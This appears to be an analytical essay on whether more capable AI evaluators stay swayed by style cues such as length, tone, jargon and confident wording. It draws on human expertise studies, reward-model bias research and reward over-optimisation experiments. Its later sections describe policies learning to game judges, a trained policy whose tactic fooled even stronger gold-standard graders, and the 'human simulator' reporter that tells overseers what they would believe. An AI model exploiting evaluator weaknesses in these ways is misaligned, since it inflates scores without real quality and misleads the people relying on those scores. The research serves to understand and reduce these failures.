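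The noise depends on the answers as well as on the evaluator. Suppose $s^2$ equals the difficulty of checking an answer divided by the evaluator's skill. If skill rises tenfold and the answers stay the same, $s^2$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the weight on style falls from 0.29 to 0.06. If the answers also become ten times harder to check, the weight stays at 0.29. The weight falls only when skill grows faster than difficulty. On a static test, style sensitivity could keep falling even if the evaluator still relies on style just as much when judging the most advanced work.

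Bai and colleagues set a similar but weaker condition for AI supervision. They thought it might work if the supervisor's capability grew in proportion to the supervised model's and the supervisor stayed aligned with its developers' goals. In the weighting model, proportional growth would stop style sensitivity from rising but would not reduce it.

The measured trend in judges only partly fits the model. Counting a bias as an excess of more than 2 verdicts in 100, Lukassen and colleagues found GPT-3.5 Turbo biased in ten of twelve tests, GPT-4o in seven and the median 2026 judge in six. With a threshold of 10 verdicts, the counts were five, two and three, so some large effects have persisted even as judges became more capable.

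One possible reason is that the model assumes the evaluator knows how informative a cue is, but biased training labels could teach the evaluator the wrong value of $r$. The model also assumes that an evaluator reads the substance whenever it can. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its judges checked whether documents were current, sometimes using an incomplete record. With the record, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, or a change that lowered its standing, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed.

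These judges could have checked the texts but didn't while the record looked authoritative. After the warning, their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. They had apparently switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, though combining the two would have given the best estimate. The test used only 24 pairs, and Claude's recovery was not statistically significant. But the paper also cites a 2026 finding that larger models defer more to false legal information when it looks authoritative. If that pattern is general, some kinds of capability could make deference worse.

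### Experts who see through empty jargon

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people, adding an empty cue to a text and comparing how experts and novices rate it. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues used irrelevant neuroscience as the cue. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and reports a new version of it. Participants read good explanations of psychological findings, which gave a reason for the finding, or bad ones, which merely restated it. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans or brain circuits that explained nothing further.

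In the original study, adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. The experts even rated good explanations with neuroscience lower than good explanations without it.

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made laypeople like circular explanations more, but not complete ones. One circular explanation was essentially that candy sparks when crushed because crushing it can produce light. Readers liked it better when it mentioned colliding "charged leptons", because they assumed that the unfamiliar term supplied the missing step. Invented words had the same effect. The advantage of jargon shrank when participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves.

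This fits the discernment argument well, because the cue worked only where the explanation left a gap that readers couldn't fill. It also suggests that AI evaluators would judge better if they answered the question themselves before judging anyone else's answer.

Mathematics can impress people in the same way. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, graduates in the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher, and graduates in other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Graduates in mathematics, science and technology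 rated it 1.3 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

General research experience did not help. The equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson cautions that the groups may have differed in more than mathematical training.

The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists probably knew more about the substance than the mathematicians did. But the mathematicians understood the cue, which was an equation. In the weighting model, this kind of expertise corrects the value of $r$ rather than reducing the noise, $s^2$, because someone who can read the equation can see that it is no evidence of quality.

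The newer neuroscience experiment supports this interpretation. Väth and colleagues collected ratings from 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to senior posts in neuroscience. The added neuroscience became less appealing as expertise rose. Their statistical model's coefficients imply that its appeal vanished between a science degree and a neuroscience doctorate. But the experts were not significantly better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some experienced academics gave high ratings to mere restatements.

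The experts had apparently learned to distrust added neuroscience without becoming better judges of the explanations. But Väth and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues that found a wide gap between experts' ratings of good and bad explanations, so it remains unsettled whether experts judge explanations better. The experts in the 2024 experiment also marked bad explanations down for the added neuroscience, much as the AI judges of 2026 mark answers down for fake citations.

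These effects may also be small to begin with. Väth and colleagues cite a review of 60 experiments that found that neuroscience had only a mild effect on laypeople. In three experiments, *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce a related effect, in which a biology explanation becomes more attractive when it includes irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry.

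### Experts who are swayed anyway

Expertise in a subject gives less protection when the work is hard to check. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two of them: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. In the main comparison, 313 reviewers accepted an invitation that named no author, then received the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% who saw no name and 23% who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's content more highly, including how well the data supported its conclusions.

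The weighting model can explain some of this. Reviewers rarely redo an analysis, so their judgments of a paper's quality are noisy, and the author's record gives them some further evidence. A swing of 42 percentage points still seems very large for a name alone. Famous names have little effect on the newest AI judges, but researchers tested this on mathematics and science questions, which are easier to check than a new finance paper.

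Professional philosophers are the closest human comparison for ethical judgment. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which moral dilemmas appeared affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise helps under more favorable conditions. They had 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects read versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing the death of one. In one version the person flips a switch to divert the boxcar, and in another they push a hiker into its path. Of the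 participants who read the switch version first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 45% of those who read the push version first.

The philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's. Those who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order effects did not shrink. The effect on general principles did not clearly recur in this study.

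Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of the other participants chose the risky response. When they were described as deaths, 79% and 83% did. In the second scenario that each participant read, the answers moved towards an even split. This counts against the defence that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference rational, because that reading should have produced the same pattern in both scenarios.

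Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing and found a slightly more favorable result. Overall, framing affected moral philosophers less than laypeople, but the difference was not significant. In one case, a man could save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' answers did not change significantly. Horvath and Wiegmann would expect a much larger gap between experts and novices in chess or mathematics.

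### Where ethical judgment falls

Feedback may explain the difference from chess and mathematics. Chess players and mathematicians often find out when they are wrong, so they can learn which appearances mislead them. Ethicists rarely get such clear feedback. AI evaluators face the same problem, because developers can check an evaluator's verdict on a proof against the right answer but have no comparable answer key for most moral advice.

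Even so, ethical judgment resembles the protected kind of expertise in some respects. If an answer to the nurse's question about the wrong dose cites a book that doesn't exist, an evaluator with wide knowledge can recognise that it is made up, as mathematicians recognised the nonsense equation. Much of the advice also depends on facts, such as whether wards that record their mistakes make fewer of them. A more capable evaluator should know these facts better and have less reason to rely on how confident the answer sounds.

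The sympathetic tone is different because it makes no claim that an evaluator could find false. In this respect, it is more like the wording of a dilemma, which swayed philosophers about as much as anyone else. The tone should still have less influence when the right answer is clear. In the trolley study, the order of the cases moved the average rating of flipping the switch by one point on a seven-point scale, but moved the rating of pushing the hiker by only 0.3. Participants were close to neutral about the switch and mostly disapproved of the push. The nurse's question may be closer to the push, since many people would agree that someone should report the error.

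With AI evaluators, unlike the philosophers, developers can also present each case in a fresh conversation, so that no earlier case affects the verdict, or present it in several wordings and average the results. This can reduce the effects of order and framing without improving moral judgment, but someone must first decide which differences in wording are irrelevant. In a comment on Horvath and Wiegmann's article, one reader suggested that describing a case in terms of saving or killing might indicate the person's intention, which some people consider morally important. A warm tone may also be relevant when the nurse wants comfort as well as advice.

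## Does training on human preferences keep style sensitivity in place?

The discernment argument assumes that an evaluator uses style only as a clue to quality. But a reward model learns to predict which answer a labeller chose, and labellers may like a warm tone or a tidy layout for its own sake. If they do, a more capable evaluator will learn that preference more accurately. According to this inheritance argument, style sensitivity could persist however capable the evaluator becomes.

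### A floor under the weight on style

One extra term in the weighting model shows the effect. Suppose labellers respond not to quality, $q$, but to

$$y = q + bz$$

where $z$ is the style cue and $b$ is the credit they give it beyond what it reveals about quality. An evaluator trained on these labels learns to estimate $y$. It can see $z$ directly, so its best estimate is the old estimate of quality plus $bz$:

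$$\hat{y} = w_x x + (w_z + b)z$$

As the evaluator gets better at reading the substance, $w_z$ shrinks to zero and the total weight on style approaches $b$. The table uses $r = 0.5$, as before, and $b = 0.1$.

| Noise in the reading ($s^2$) | Weight on style, unbiased labels | Weight on style, biased labels | Verdicts changed per 100, unbiased labels | Verdicts changed per 100, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
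| 4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 19 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 |

The labellers' taste is hard to notice in a weak evaluator, where it changes only one or two extra verdicts in 100, but it accounts for most of the weight on style once the noise falls to 0.1. Style sensitivity could therefore decline for a long time and still reach a floor, which measurements on mediocre evaluators would not reveal.

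The term $b$ can also be negative. If labellers slightly dislike padding, with $b = -0.1$, the total weight on length falls from 0.19 when the noise is 1 to −0.04 when it is 0.1. The evaluator would go from rewarding length to penalising it, with no change in the labels. Judges made this reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the models of 2026, though deliberate training against wordiness could also have caused it.

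There is good evidence that some labels are biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a bias in pairwise labels produces a reward model that scores agreeing with the user above correcting them. They contrast this with tasks where a proof checker or software tests supply the reward. Developers can fix a faulty checker, whereas a bias in a reward model reflects what the labellers liked. The inheritance argument therefore applies most strongly where no checker exists, as with the nurse's question about the wrong dose.

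### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise an older form of this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is really happening. People train the reporter on cases they understand well enough to answer the questions themselves.

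Two very different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" tells people what the AI has worked out. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the same video would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is safe. As long as people make no mistakes in the training answers, both reporters give the same answers in training, so training might produce either. Any mistake favours the human simulator, because it "correctly copies the mistake".

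An evaluator can likewise estimate $q$, whether the advice to the nurse is sound, or $y$, whether a typical labeller would choose it. More capability improves both estimates. A very capable evaluator estimating $y$ could detect that the cited book doesn't exist, predict that most labellers wouldn't check, and still give the answer credit for the citation, so its greater knowledge wouldn't reduce the citation's influence.

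The weighting model suggests that training may put only weak pressure on an evaluator to simulate labellers. With $b = 0.1$, an evaluator that reads quality perfectly and ignores the labellers' taste has a mean squared error of only 0.01 in predicting labels whose variance is 1.11. Modest changes to training might be enough to favour this evaluator. But because its error is so small, developers would struggle to use accuracy on held-out labels to tell it apart from an evaluator that simulates the labellers.

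Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about handling mistakes in the data. They suggested penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken, and relabelling the few examples that most push training towards the human simulator. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects the problem to return with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels will always model the labeller. A preference for style is harder to remove than occasional mistakes, because it can affect a large share of the labels and can't be traced to a few examples.

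### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a reward model's reliance on style changes as it learns from more human preferences. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of replies from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, and the one with the higher net vote counted as preferred.

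They measured reliance on style with the phi coefficient, which gives the correlation between two yes-or-no variables on a scale from −1 to 1. For each held-out pair, they recorded which reply was longer, which the model preferred and which the voters preferred, to compare how closely the model's choices and the votes followed length. They did the same for markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text.

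At first, the models' choices correlated more strongly with length and markdown than the votes did. These correlations tended to fall with more data and larger models, but they stayed higher than in the votes. Length mattered more than markdown throughout. A model quickly learned that longer replies tend to win, and learned the exceptions more slowly. Very early in training, it picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer reply had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed roughly stable, while the second kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

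Wang and colleagues interpret this as early over-reliance on style that further training corrects. That supports the discernment argument, but it doesn't show that further training would reduce the reliance to zero. In the weighting model, the correlation between an evaluator's scores and a cue equals the labels' correlation with the cue divided by the scores' correlation with the labels. If an evaluator predicts the labels poorly, its scores will therefore correlate more strongly with the cue than the labels do, even if it has learned as well as it could. As its predictions improve, its correlation with the cue falls towards the labels' own.

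With $b = 0.1$, the evaluator's correlation with the cue falls from 0.73 to 0.59 as noise drops from 1 to 0.1, and approaches 0.57 as noise nears zero. With unbiased labels, it falls from 0.66 to 0.52 over the same range and approaches 0.50. Both curves have the same shape, and neither approaches zero because good answers do have more of the cue. Wang and colleagues point out that longer forum replies often reflect more effort. Their measure can't separate this link between length and quality from a taste for length, so the decline they found would look much the same whether or not the voters were biased.

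Another experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence about the benefit of model size. The researchers trained models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three smaller preference datasets, without the forum votes. In one test, the models had to reject chat answers with planted factual errors. The table shows their accuracy before and after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

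| Preference data | 7B, uncorrected | 7B, corrected | 72B, uncorrected | 72B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 52% | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 57% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 57% | 82% | 77% | 86% |

The correction added 23 to 26 points for the smaller model but only 3 to 9 for the larger one, although both had learned from the same labels. For all three datasets, it also helped the larger model less on two other tests with attractive but flawed answers. These gains somewhat overstate the harm from style, because the correction is fitted to the test. Still, the labels can't have made most of the smaller model's reliance on style unavoidable, since the larger model avoided it.

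### When models like a cue more than people do

Evaluators do not simply copy the preferences in their labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten answers to measure how the difference in a cue between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the study's five cues, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the model clearly favoured cues that people mildly disliked.

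Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs of answers from their reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The second imbalance is small, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on most jargon pairs. The researchers conclude that models may turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

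The weighting model explains part of this. In the rewritten pairs the substance stays fixed, so people's choices depend on $b$ alone, while the evaluator's depend on $w_z + b$. Jargon is a plausible example. Knowledgeable authors use more technical terms, so labellers may often choose an answer with jargon because it is well informed, but still dislike jargon added for no reason. An evaluator that can't judge the knowledge directly would learn to favour the jargon. This part of its preference should fade as it becomes more capable.

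The models' preference for vague answers is harder to explain. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the labels in the training data as in the experiment, so the training data apparently did not particularly encourage this preference. Yet the models disagreed with people on most of the vague pairs too. Vague answers may share some other feature with good ones, or the models may have favoured vagueness before they were trained on the labels.

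Evaluators that are more biased than humans show that copying human bias is only one source of the problem, though they don't refute the inheritance argument. The current size of a bias is therefore a poor guide to how small it could become. An evaluator could lose most of its bias toward a cue and still keep the part that came from its labellers or from earlier training.

### Biases from before the labels

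Some of a reward model's preferences may come from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from a huge amount of text. Later labels may not remove them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own usual instruction data and, separately, on the other's, three times with different random settings. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect.

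Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the instruction data had caused the biases. On a measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. But even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped considerably.

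Later training could still turn a negligible bias into a large one. In belief bias, one of the 32 biases, a conclusion's believability affects whether a valid argument seems valid. Its score was close to zero in both pretrained models. After each model's usual instruction training, it was 0.50 in T5 and −0.32 in OLMo, and most of the models with swapped data kept the direction of their pretrained model. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, and instruction training made it larger.

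The study is limited as evidence about evaluators because it tested decisions rather than judgments of answers, and instruction training rather than training on preferences. The two main models also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here includes architecture as well as training text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-word reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, a Llama-based model ranked forms of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based model ranked forms of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had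 trained both on the same preference data.

The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models. When they compared chat models from the two families, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with model size. They also trained their own reward models on different sources and amounts of preference data and described the difference as "surprisingly durable".

This is strong evidence that identical labels don't produce identical evaluators, but weaker evidence that style sensitivity will last. The question about the greatest thing ever has no right answer, so being more discerning doesn't help an evaluator, and the score depends on the taste it started with. A flawed proof in a polished layout contains an error that a more discerning evaluator could find. If pretraining also leaves a taste for certain tones or formats, we should expect it to matter most on questions that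 come closer to having no right answer, including some ethical ones.

### Which biases remain in leading reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public ranking and one much older. In their length test, they paired each wrong solution to a primary-school mathematics problem with a right one, which was either similar in length or padded from about 170 words to nearly 480. The old model did little better than chance when the lengths were similar but chose the right solution much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose the right solution less often when it was padded.

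Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for length. According to Fein and colleagues, such efforts can create a bias against length. In the weighting model, the developers pushed $b$ past zero. This is direct evidence, at least for reward models, that training against wordiness can overcorrect.

All five models still preferred confident wording. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Every model also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, so training a policy on these scores would reward it more for stating a mistake confidently than for hedging it.

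The models also tended to agree with users. The researchers took questions that a model had judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then endorsed the wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases. Agreement is not a style cue, since it changes the substance of an answer, but the result bears on the discernment argument because the models endorsed wrong answers even though they had already identified the right ones.

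Both size and training data made a difference. Of two Qwen3 models trained with the same recipe, the one with 0.6 billion parameters endorsed 43% of the wrong suggestions, and the one with 8 billion endorsed 24%. Two other models, built by different developers on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, endorsed 31% and 58%. All five models are small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a far more capable evaluator would endorse wrong suggestions.

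Fein and colleagues also found a cue missing from earlier lists of biases. They measured how much more typical each answer was of one language model's writing than of other models' writing, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. The leading reward models were about as sensitive to this cue as the old one. Answers from these families of language models are common in preference datasets, so reward models may have learned to recognise a familiar way of writing.

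Some of these biases were easy to reduce without new labels. To correct for length, the researchers compared a reward model's internal activity on padded and concise answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that direction before the model produced a score. The same method reduced biases involving hedging and the order of options, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one point. The method failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with users, because removing the tendency to endorse wrong suggestions also made the models less likely to endorse right ones. The researchers expect the preference for familiar writing to be hard to correct with simple methods too.

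### Changing the labels

Developers can influence $b$, which the inheritance argument treats as fixed, because they choose who labels the data and what the labelers are asked to do. The forum-vote study found that careful annotation can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested how much adding length and formatting to their model's scores improved predictions of three sets of labels. It helped considerably with votes from the public and labels from GPT-4, but barely with HelpSteer2, for which trained annotators followed written guidelines and several people judged each answer.

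This shows that the trained annotators gave length and formatting about as much weight as the model did, and less than the public or GPT-4 did, but it doesn't prove that they ignored style. The study also didn't control for emotional tone, the cue that had the largest effect on the 2026 judges. But HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, so developers can train on helpfulness and leave out the verbosity rating.

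Good labels alone were not enough. Before the correction for style, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 was right only 52% of the time on the planted errors. After training on 7,000 pairs, it still seems to have used style as a shortcut.

Developers can also add training examples that penalise the shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer contained a particular cue, used GPT-4o to add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and left general accuracy almost unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

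For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had not favored either cue more than people did, so training them against it moved them further from people's preferences. The method always puts the cue on the losing answer, which lowers $b$ whether or not it was too high. Developers therefore need to know how much people value a cue before correcting for it.

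Prompted judges can respond to new instructions without new training. Wang and colleagues compared two benchmarks that use AI judges, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Arena Hard's prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer first and to value concise replies, and its results changed little after a correction for style. AlpacaEval's prompt asks which output is best "from a human perspective", which is close to telling the judge to simulate a human, and its uncorrected scores closely tracked length. But the prompts differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which instruction made the difference.

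Replacing human labellers with AI won't necessarily remove the inherited bias, since GPT-4's labels were biased towards style much as the public's votes were. Using AI to clean human labels carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues used a strong reward model to discard forum pairs where its preference differed from the voters'. On standard benchmarks, a new model trained only on the discarded pairs scored about as far below chance as one trained on the kept pairs scored above it. They concluded that the filter had mainly selected pairs that matched the reward model's own preferences, which the next model would then learn. If those preferences include a bias towards style, filtering will pass it on.

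## What happens when a policy is trained to please the evaluator?

Training a policy to please an evaluator shifts its answers toward whatever the evaluator rewards, whereas a static test keeps the answers fixed. In experiments, policies have repeatedly learned to raise their scores without improving their answers. Stronger evaluators have usually delayed or reduced this failure but have not prevented it.

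### How score and quality come apart

Over-optimisation develops gradually. Early in training, the policy's answers resemble those the evaluator learned from, and the high-scoring ones are mostly better. The training algorithm makes them more common, so score and quality rise together. But the evaluator also overrates some answers, perhaps because they are padded or sound confident, and the algorithm reinforces these too. As the policy runs out of easy improvements, more of its gains in score come from the evaluator's mistakes. It also drifts towards kinds of answer that the evaluator has rarely seen and scores less reliably. Eventually the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

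The weighting model shows why low style sensitivity may not be enough. With biased labels, an evaluator with a noisy reading of the substance gave style a weight of 0.39, and one with a reading ten times more precise gave it 0.16. Suppose a policy trained against the first evaluator raises a style cue by 2 standard deviations without changing the substance. Its score rises by 0.39 × 2 = 0.78. If a policy trained against the second evaluator raises the cue by 5 standard deviations, its score rises by 0.16 × 5 = 0.80, so the second evaluator's error is slightly larger even though it is much less sensitive to style.

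Whether a policy would push that far depends on the training, including the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. If style can vary independently of substance, the best push equals the weight on style divided by the strength of that penalty. A penalty that leads to a push of 2 against the first evaluator would lead to a push of only 0.8 against the second, with an error of 0.13. A push of 5 against the second would require a penalty about six times weaker. Better discernment therefore helps a great deal if the training pressure stays the same. But developers have reason to train longer and with looser limits against an evaluator they trust, which could cancel the benefit.

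In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics problems against seven AI judges with known weaknesses. For each weakness, they multiplied how often the policy produced the relevant kind of answer before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the weakness with the highest product. The weakness with the highest rate of wrong acceptance matched the one exploited first in only six of those runs.

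A judge's static accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited one judge in all three runs, but exploited a less accurate judge from the same family in only one. They exploited no judge on easy problems, where they could often earn the reward honestly. The researchers had first trained the policy to occasionally produce answers that exploited the judges, because it almost never did so by itself. The experiment therefore shows which weakness a policy finds first rather than how often policies find one.

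### Larger reward models delay the decline

Tracking true quality during training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold-standard" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a policy's answers against each smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest. Finally, the gold-standard model scored the results.

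The small model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold-standard score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ stays the same, halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it, but quality still declines after the peak for any $\beta$ above zero. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality peaked higher and at a larger $d$. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log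 d$ in place of the second $d$.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. In the simplest case, they would make the score overstate the improvement, but quality would still rise.

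They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. But they tested only these two sizes and warned against extrapolating to models that can actively manipulate an evaluator.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design to study the effect of more preference data. Their gold-standard model had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true gain rose only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. According to their theory, the useful amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of that number. In the simplest version of this law, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the useful amount of optimisation and raises the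 best gain by about 40%.

The proof assumes that the quality of one answer is no guide to the quality of another, so an evaluator can't use comparisons to learn about answers outside its data. This assumption doesn't hold for an evaluator that can check an argument for itself. The limit therefore applies most clearly where an evaluator has to learn people's tastes from labels.

A gold-standard model can make mistakes too, so experiments with exact answers provide a useful check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on primary-school mathematics problems against judges that had no answer key. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for one policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy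 stayed at 33%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. In every replication run, training against one type of flawed checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

### A weaker policy can mislead a stronger judge

Reasoning makes many judges more accurate on static tests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes them safer to train against. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models as judges to predict these scores. Some judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, predicted the score directly, while others, with up to 8 billion, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three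 small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

With the non-reasoning evaluators, the result matched the 2022 experiments. Most policies eventually earned the top score from their own evaluator, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger evaluators allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither the largest evaluators nor a penalty for drifting from the starting point prevented it.

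With the reasoning evaluators, the gold-standard scores kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. By the measure used in 2022, this would count as success. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned a tactic that also misled the gold-standard model, and that the answers were of little use to the person asking. One policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator, beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard model's instructions several times to counter the tactic, without success.

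The Llama policy was much weaker than gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, so a policy evidently doesn't need to be more capable than an evaluator to mislead it. The policy could learn what worked from more than a million scored attempts, while the judges evaluated each answer without that history. The other two policies did less well on the benchmark, so this outcome is not inevitable.

The evaluators' training probably mattered. The reasoning evaluators had learned from the gold-standard model's written reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots. When the researchers left out this step, the policies misled only the evaluator they trained against and scored poorly with the gold-standard model.

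Static agreement with the gold standard did not predict these differences. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 4-billion-parameter evaluator trained on the written reasoning scored 85.9, and an 8-billion-parameter evaluator trained without it scored 86.0. A non-reasoning evaluator with a written checklist for each prompt scored 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning evaluator, but policies trained against it still over-optimised. Tests of sensitivity to length, tone or citations probably would not have revealed the tactic either.

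### Stronger graders and incomplete rubrics

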